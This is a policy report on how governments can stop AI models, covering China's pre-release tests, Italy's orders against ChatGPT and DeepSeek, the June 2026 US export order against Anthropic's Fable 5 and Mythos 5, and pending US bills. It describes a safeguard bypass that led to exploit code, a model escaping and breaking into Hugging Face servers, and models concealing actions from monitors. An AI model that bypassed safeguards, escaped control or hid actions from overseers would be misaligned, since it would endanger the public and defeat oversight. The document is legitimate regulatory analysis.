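Unlike these states, China requires a check before release. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers public chatbots. The procedure is called a filing but works much like approval regulation, because the provider must wait for the authorities to accept the file.

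A technical document of February 2024, later developed into a national standard, set out what the provider must test:

| What is tested | Required result |
|---|---|
| At least 4,000 items of training data, checked by people | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to at least 1,000 questions from the provider's test bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | It refuses at least 95% |
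| Questions that the model should answer | It refuses no more than 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. The document lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of personal rights. Most of them concern what a model writes. A model that is very good at breaking into computer systems could pass, because the required scores do not measure that ability.

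The pass marks also allow many failures. A model that gives 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions meets the 90% requirement. That failure rate may be tolerable for a chatbot that sometimes writes something offensive, but it would be far too lenient for safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon.

By the end of March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 generative AI services, so the process has not stopped the industry from releasing products. That count does not show how strict the process is, because the regulator publishes the services it accepts but not the number it rejects. Nobody can therefore calculate a rejection rate to compare with the 8.9% of drug trials that the FDA put on hold. A provider that fails can correct the problems and try again, but it may not offer the service to the public in the meantime. The authorities can order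 an unregistered service to stop.

The measures do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model and use it for its own research without passing any of these tests.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy stopped a leading AI service before the country had a law on AI. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting it on a large scale to train its models, produced inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

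OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. OpenAI had to:

- explain its use of data to users and to other people whose data it had used in training;
- name a suitable legal basis for that use;
- let people object to it, and correct or delete false information about them;
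- ask users to confirm their age.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks, with new privacy notices, an objection form and an age question. OpenAI regained permission through these changes and a promise to introduce a stronger age check by the Garante's end-of-September deadline.

This was a suspension with a workable exit condition, much like Brazil's later order to Meta. The Garante told OpenAI what was wrong, and OpenAI could fix most of it by changing forms and notices. If the Garante had required ChatGPT never to state anything false about a person, the service might still be unavailable in Italy, because OpenAI did not know how to achieve that.

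The investigation continued after the service came back. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The judgment came almost three years after the month-long stop had ended, so it could only spare OpenAI the penalty.

In January 2025 the Garante issued its next stop order, and this time the service did not return. The order barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek had also released its model's weights, so people in Italy could still run copies on their own machines.

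### Which of these laws reach development

| Law | Can an authority stop release or public service? | Can it stop training or internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Yes, in the EU | Disputed, though required safeguards might affect both |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, for prohibited practices | It can stop prohibited uses, but not training |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No |
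| China's interim measures | Yes, before launch | No, if the service is not public |
| European data protection law, as used in Italy | Yes, where the service breaks data rules | Only where the work uses personal data unlawfully |

These laws would have given regulators little power over OpenAI's internal research model, which played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face break-in. China's test would not have applied because the model had no public users. California could have received OpenAI's own summary of the risks. The Garante could have acted only if OpenAI was misusing personal data. The Commission would have had the best claim to act, but only after the model had escaped, according to one of its officials.

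Most other countries are less prepared to control even deployment. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment. They used public information up to the end of August 2026, so their assessment covers only the first weeks of the Commission's new powers.

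## The US export licence order that took two models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two frontier models off the market in a single evening, whereas the European Commission has so far only talked about recalling one. No federal AI law gave the department that power, so it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Anthropic, which had released both models three days earlier, switched them off for every customer in the world, including Americans.

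### A voluntary review and a new model

Ten days before the shutdown, President Donald Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. Their developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners.

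The order's section on the review does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. A later clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. Trump had therefore declined to create a licensing power, but the Commerce Department kept any it already had.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, to leave a safety margin.

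The voluntary review did not exist yet. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody had objected. But on the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning.

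Accounts of the following day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes and was given no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

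### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The department had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

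The letter also needed less agreement within the government than an ordinary licence decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that these letters do not need their sign-off, according to S&P Global (2026). There was no review across departments in this case.

News Times (2026) reproduces the central instruction from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The restriction on foreign persons mattered most because, under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. American citizens and permanent residents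 are not foreign persons, so Anthropic could still lawfully serve them.

Anthropic had no reliable way to tell users' nationality. R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, points out that people sign up for an AI service with an email address and a form that doesn't ask their nationality. They can disguise their location with common software, and even a true location would not have shown that an engineer in San Francisco was Canadian. Anthropic could therefore comply only by taking the models offline for everyone.

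Lutnick seems to have intended this. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of Lutnick's call that evening with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. When Amodei said the order meant that "we can't have the model out", Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If Anthropic can check these reliably, a future order against foreign users would leave American customers connected. A government that wanted to cut off all users would then need another legal tool.

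Lutnick's letter worked much like an FDA hold on a drug trial, except that the FDA tells the company what to correct. The letter cited legal powers but gave no specific details of the danger, so Anthropic had to work out what to fix.

### What the bypass showed

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, gave the administration's version the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and had imposed the control "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks's claim that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

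Kessler later told Congress that the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessments.

Anthropic gave a much less alarming account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

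Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, agreed that the response was disproportionate. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

These comparisons weaken the government's case but do not settle it. Even if a bypass yields only a harmless answer, it shows that the safeguards can fail. If Fable 5 had far more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards than GPT-5.5 did, a bypass of Fable 5 could matter more even when both models gave the same answer. Anthropic's reply is, in effect, that the researchers had not reached such abilities, only a task inside the safety margin, which the classifiers block out of caution although it is unlikely to be dangerous.

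Zvi suggests trying the bypass on problems that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models cannot. Success would support the government's position, and failure would support Anthropic's. The tests that Anthropic described covered the problems in Amazon's report. Anthropic also made the broader claim that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it had an interest in getting its product restored.

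The dispute also depends on what a government should be trying to prevent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls on added risk from controls on capability. An added-risk test favours Anthropic, because a model stays available if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability justifies control, whatever other models can do. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the capability test, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so the test could stop far more models.

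Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government did this to every developer. Such a rule could plausibly lead to a de facto moratorium, since Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model immune to bypasses. But the government did not apply the rule to everyone, and it eventually let Fable 5 return without perfect safeguards.

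It also did not publish the rule it was applying. Hoefer notes that CAISI already tested frontier models, but that no public standard linked its findings to particular restrictions, so outsiders could not check whether Anthropic's rivals would have received the same letter for the same fault.

Anthropic's other dispute with the administration added to the suspicion that the June letter was retaliation. In February the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That ruling concerned a different department and does not show that the June letter was retaliation. The Commerce Department could have answered the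 suspicion much better with a published threshold.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

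Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, though his view depended on what the government was controlling. He was writing on 15 June, before the letter became public.

| What the government might control | Argument for treating it as an export | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | Customers never receive them, so a control would mainly reach foreign employees |
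| Dangerous answers | Information needed to develop or use controlled items can itself be "technology" | The letter names whole models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | Foreign rivals could learn the model's abilities by questioning it | Export law has not traditionally covered remote use of software |

The last theory is the weakest, and the order needed it to justify cutting off ordinary foreign customers. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote access to software as outside export controls when no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

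Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the letter became public, expresses more doubt than Rozenshtein does. Under export law, a "release" usually means handing over the technology, for example by showing somebody the source code. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code.

A rival could put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay argues that this possibility shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a deemed export, since the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

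The worldwide scope raises a separate problem, because section 744.22 concerns listed countries, while the letter covered Canada and Britain as well as China. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual support to a finding of military-intelligence risk, but says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, argued among other things that the government had exceeded its powers under export law. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging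 the controls in court, so no judge decided whether remote access is an export.

### How access came back

While the models were offline, officials described two different conditions for their return. Sacks said the administration would lift the control once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could meet the first condition itself but had to wait for the government to meet the second. A stop that lasts until the government is ready has the same kind of exit condition as a pause, even when it covers only one company.

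The government restored access in stages.

| Period | Customers' access to Fable 5 | Customers' access to Mythos 5 | Anthropic's foreign employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 June | None | None | Barred from both without a licence |
| 26 to 30 June | None | Approved organisations | Allowed to use Mythos 5 |
| From 1 July | Public access restored | Approved organisations, with more to follow | Allowed to use both |

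In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick found Mythos 5's safeguards adequate for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline longer because it was meant for anyone, whereas trust in Mythos 5's users had made up for its having weaker safeguards than Fable 5.

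Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, which makes Fable 5 less convenient to use.

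Anthropic also gave four undertakings when the controls ended:

- It will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for testing.
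- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Most of this concerns future models and would not have fixed the fault Amazon found. It isn't clear whether the classifier would have ended the stop without the undertakings. The undertakings are not licence conditions, because the government withdrew the requirement instead of granting a licence. If Anthropic broke one, it would have no licence to lose, but Lutnick could send another letter.

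Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging bypasses. The scale would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it could be turned into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure. A regulator could use such a scale to say in advance which bypasses justify a recall, although the companies drafting it have an interest in a high threshold for recalls.

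### What happened inside Anthropic

The order restricted Anthropic's internal use of the models because it covered the company's foreign employees. Axios reported that this affected the company immediately, as many of its foreign-born staff needed the models for their work. Those who had become citizens or permanent residents could still lawfully use them, and the order did not affect Anthropic's older models.

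The order did not prohibit training. Anthropic's two statements about the suspension do not mention a halt to training, and the new classifier shows that some development continued. The classifier is a small system built to repair an existing product, so it is not evidence about the pace of work on the next frontier model. But there is no sign that the order stopped development at Anthropic or elsewhere.

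On the night of the shutdown, Albergotti (2026) suggested in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the pause AI safety experts had wanted might finally have happened. He reasoned that if other laboratories faced the same restriction, developing frontier models would become unprofitable, and perhaps illegal because so many foreigners work on them. The government did not extend the restriction to other laboratories, and after two weeks it lifted the bar on Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5. In this report's terms, the order was a suspension of one company's products.

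Export law could still slow development in the way Albergotti described. A long-lasting order could keep foreign researchers away from a model even if the order never mentioned training. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude some of the people needed to fix the fault that worried the government, and would eventually make it hard for American companies to recruit abroad.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

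OpenAI accepted restrictions on its next model without a public order. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 to around 20 partners, with the government approving each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not limits this severe. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary and temporary and objected to making government control of access the long-term default.

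The order against Anthropic may have made OpenAI more willing to agree, but it wasn't the only reason. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick two days before the launch.

Kessler openly linked voluntary review to export controls when he appeared before Congress. Congressman Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. A developer that declines a review therefore risks having its release blocked, even though the executive order does not require participation.

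## Bills in the US Congress that would let government stop a model

The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June because it had no law designed for stopping an AI model. Several members of Congress want to create one, but Congress had passed none of their bills by early December 2026. Three of the bills have a published text: the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. None of the three would require a developer to prove that a model is safe before training or releasing it.

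### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. This power would cover any developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting both the original run and later reinforcement training. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July.

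A new under secretary for AI security could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let somebody build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could extend the power to cover it.

Before issuing a final order, the secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk, both foreseeable and material, that the developer's work will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

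- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes information that people can already find elsewhere, but other AI models do not count as a source. That would weaken the defence Anthropic used in June, when it pointed out that rival models could find the same software flaws. A developer could still argue that help from a rival's public model is "publicly available" and so falls outside the first item on the list.

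The secretary would act in stages.

| Stage | What the secretary needs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days |
| Final order | A written finding with facts and reasons | 90 days |
| Renewal | A new finding based on the facts at that time | Up to 90 days each, with no limit on the number |

If the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have to decide within 30 days, by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April unless a final order had replaced it, and a final order issued that day would run until 14 July. The secretary could therefore stop a model for about four and a half months before having to renew the order.

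The secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but may skip this step if the danger is too imminent. At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the hearing officer can be someone the secretary chose, so the developer may not face an independent judge until after the final order.

Every FRONTIER order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The secretary must answer a request within 14 days, and must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria or the danger has passed. These terms give a developer much more than Anthropic got in June. They are also more generous to the developer than an FDA hold on a drug trial, because a FRONTIER order lapses if the secretary does nothing.

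The secretary can issue an order even when nobody knows how to make the model safe. The developer would then have no obvious way to end the stop, which could last as long as the secretary kept making new findings.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model that the developer trains substantially on its outputs. This prevents a developer from escaping the order by slightly retraining and renaming the model. But developers often use one model to produce training material for the next, so an order against a single model could also hold up a company's next generation of models.

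A developer that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. People who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it files a yearly statement of who owns the company and whom to contact, and pays a fee. This resembles a licence, but the bill sets no safety condition for filing, and the penalty for failing to file is only $10,000 a day.

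Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire government-licensed assessors. The assessors would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. If they found no imminent risk but thought the risks outweighed the benefits, they would recommend corrections, and the developer could carry on. In the earlier example of 100 models, the 60 with inconclusive results would therefore go ahead, perhaps with a critical report.

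### What the bill would take away from other authorities

The FRONTIER Act would make these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an order issued in any other way. The Commerce Department could still try to use export controls and cite another reason, such as foreign military use. A court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

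As introduced, the bill would also prevent states from enforcing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. Its definition of audits appears broad enough to include any requirement, based on catastrophic risk, to get approval before training or releasing a model. If so, California could not create its own approval scheme, even though the federal bill has none.

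Trahan has been changing this part. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her new version would override only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that she circulated a summary on 19 November but had not released a bill text a week later. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency orders. But if states could keep stricter laws, a state might require developers to get approval, and a model without it could then be legal under federal rules but illegal in that state.

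### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the homeland security secretary the power to stop a model. The secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would have to maintain a working way to shut down their systems.

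The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at ordinary cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A start-up with one dangerous model and few customers would not be covered at first. But the cybersecurity agency would revise these definitions every year and could widen them without further action by Congress.

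The secretary could act only after a "covered incident" had occurred outside red-teaming (testing in which people attack a system to find its faults) or other structured testing. There are four kinds:

- somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
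- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escapes control, for instance by removing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

The secretary's response must be proportionate, and could range from suspending one suspicious account to shutting down the whole system. The bill does not list training among the things the secretary can stop, but a complete shutdown could also halt reinforcement training, because that requires running the model.

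The bill sets no deadline or criteria for lifting an order, and it does not oblige the secretary to restore a system even after the company has repaired it. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. In drug regulation, by contrast, a new trial can begin if the FDA doesn't respond. A company could also challenge an order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

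The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the weights of a stopped model, so it could restart the same system later. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act, but no prison sentence.

### A compulsory test with no pass mark

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require the developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department could demand the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

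The bill requires developers to take part in the evaluations, but their models do not have to pass. A company that had handed over everything the department asked for could release its model the day after the model failed every test. Refusing to share the weights would block release even if the model were harmless. The bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer, so a developer that refused could keep using its model internally, though it would still owe the daily fine.

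The bill could also cause a short moratorium by accident. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, but the ban on deploying without taking part has no delayed start. On a strict reading, nobody subject to the ban could legally deploy until the programme opened. A court or the department might well avoid this reading, and Congress could fix the problem with one sentence.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the department would get no power to regulate AI companies, but calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly become active regulation. The bill supports this prediction, since it would require the energy secretary to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days, covering standards, certification and licensing. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including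 nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Two drafts without a published text

In October Anthropic's representatives showed lawmakers their own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on reporting by Politico and Reuters, the draft uses the FRONTIER Act's figures of 50 people and $1 billion but lists fewer dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The draft apparently would not cover a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon.

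Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary acts first and the developer goes to court afterwards. If a judge took two weeks to decide, the model would stay available during that time under Anthropic's draft but be offline under the FRONTIER Act. Going to a judge first protects developers from mistaken orders, but leaves the public exposed to the model for longer when the order is right.

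The draft would also bar every other part of the government from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule because it lost two products for more than two weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

A third group has been negotiating in the Senate: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of their September draft. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some of the most advanced models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal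 court. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the tests.

| Bill or draft | Who decides | What they must find | Can it stop training or internal use? | How a stop ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | An imminent risk above 50 casualties or $1 billion | Yes, both | It lapses unless renewed, or the secretary lifts it |
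| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Not expressly, though a shutdown could halt both | The secretary or a court ends it |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Congress, in the bill itself | The developer has not taken part in testing | No | The developer complies |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk above 50 casualties or $1 billion | It can stop use, but its effect on training is unclear | Not reported |
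| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | The model is unsafe, by a standard still under discussion | Reports mention only release | Not reported |

### An outright ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would stop much more, combining a permanent ban with a pause and the approval scheme mentioned earlier. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that it would bar superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control of Congress* puts the pause threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, and the maximum penalty at 20 years in prison.

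As in Manheim's 2023 plan, approval regulation would replace the pause once the government had a working review process. The ban on superintelligence would stay in force unless Congress passed another law to remove it.

The ban's scope would depend on how it defined superintelligence. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured computer systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Existing models speed up research, and some have broken into other companies' systems. The ban might therefore cover models already in use if a system needed only one of these abilities to count as superintelligence, but it would cover far fewer models if a system needed all of them.

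Representative Ro Khanna plans a related bill. Crowell & Moring reports that it would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until Congress has put safeguards in place. That would be a pause on one kind of model, and again only the government could meet the condition for ending it.

### A model that escapes before release

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. The model gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's servers, much as OpenAI's agents did in July. The break-in causes $5 million in damage but hurts nobody, and the developer wants to keep training the model.

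The FRONTIER Act could apply to this case, because it covers development and internal use and has no exception for tests. The developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours. The secretary could issue an order even though the damage was small, because the secretary has to consider what could happen next. But the secretary would need evidence of an impending incident that could cause more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 casualties. Such evidence might exist if copies of the model were still running on other people's machines. It would be much harder to find if the developer had recovered the model and closed the gap.

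Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would first have to overcome the exclusion for structured testing. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the secretary could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the model got out of that environment. The developer could reply that the break-in was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

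The secretary would also have to show that the bill covers an unreleased model. The bill applies only to a company that offers "such technology" to others and earns money from it. If those words mean the particular model, the bill doesn't cover one that has never gone on sale, but if they mean the company's AI systems in general, OpenAI would easily qualify. Broadband Breakfast compares both limits with the facts of the Hugging Face break-in and leaves open whether the bill would cover a similar incident.

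Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent in that break-in combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased model. On the narrow reading, the secretary might have power over the product customers were using but not over the unreleased model.

The Risk Evaluation Act would apply as soon as the developer started the training run. The Energy Department could demand the escaped model's weights and test the model, but could not stop the training. If the developer cooperated, the developer could later release the model regardless of what the department found.

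Anthropic's draft lists evasion of a developer's control as a danger, so the Commerce Department could ask a judge to act, but the same $1 billion threshold would apply. The Senate draft's power to block releases would not stop the training. The Sanders and Casar pause would have applied before the test, because it would have barred the developer from training a model with more than 10^25 operations.

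### Whether the bar is too high

The main argument against a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is that a model could repeatedly do serious harm without reaching it. The FRONTIER Act counts each incident separately, so there would be no ground for an emergency order if a model were likely to cause ten accidents that each injured 40 people, or 400 casualties in total.

The threshold also depends more on the size of the possible harm than on its probability. A model with a 90% chance of causing $900 million of damage has an expected loss of $810 million, while one with a 2% chance of causing $2 billion has an expected loss of $40 million. Only the second could meet the bill's definition, if a 2% risk counts as "material".

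The requirement that the danger be imminent makes it even harder to justify stopping a model. Testers may be able to prove that a model can design a weapon, but they can rarely show that somebody is about to use it to do so. By the time they can, stopping the model may no longer prevent the harm.

The objection to a lower bar is that it would let officials stop almost any model they disliked. The Kill Switch Act shows how this could happen. Its thresholds of ten deaths or $100 million look lower than those in the FRONTIER Act, but they apply only to harm that has already occurred. Its rule on concealment, however, requires no harm. If a model hid one trivial action from a monitoring system while working for a customer, the homeland security secretary would have grounds for an order. If most frontier models do this occasionally, the secretary could choose which company to act against, limited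 mainly by the duty to respond proportionately.

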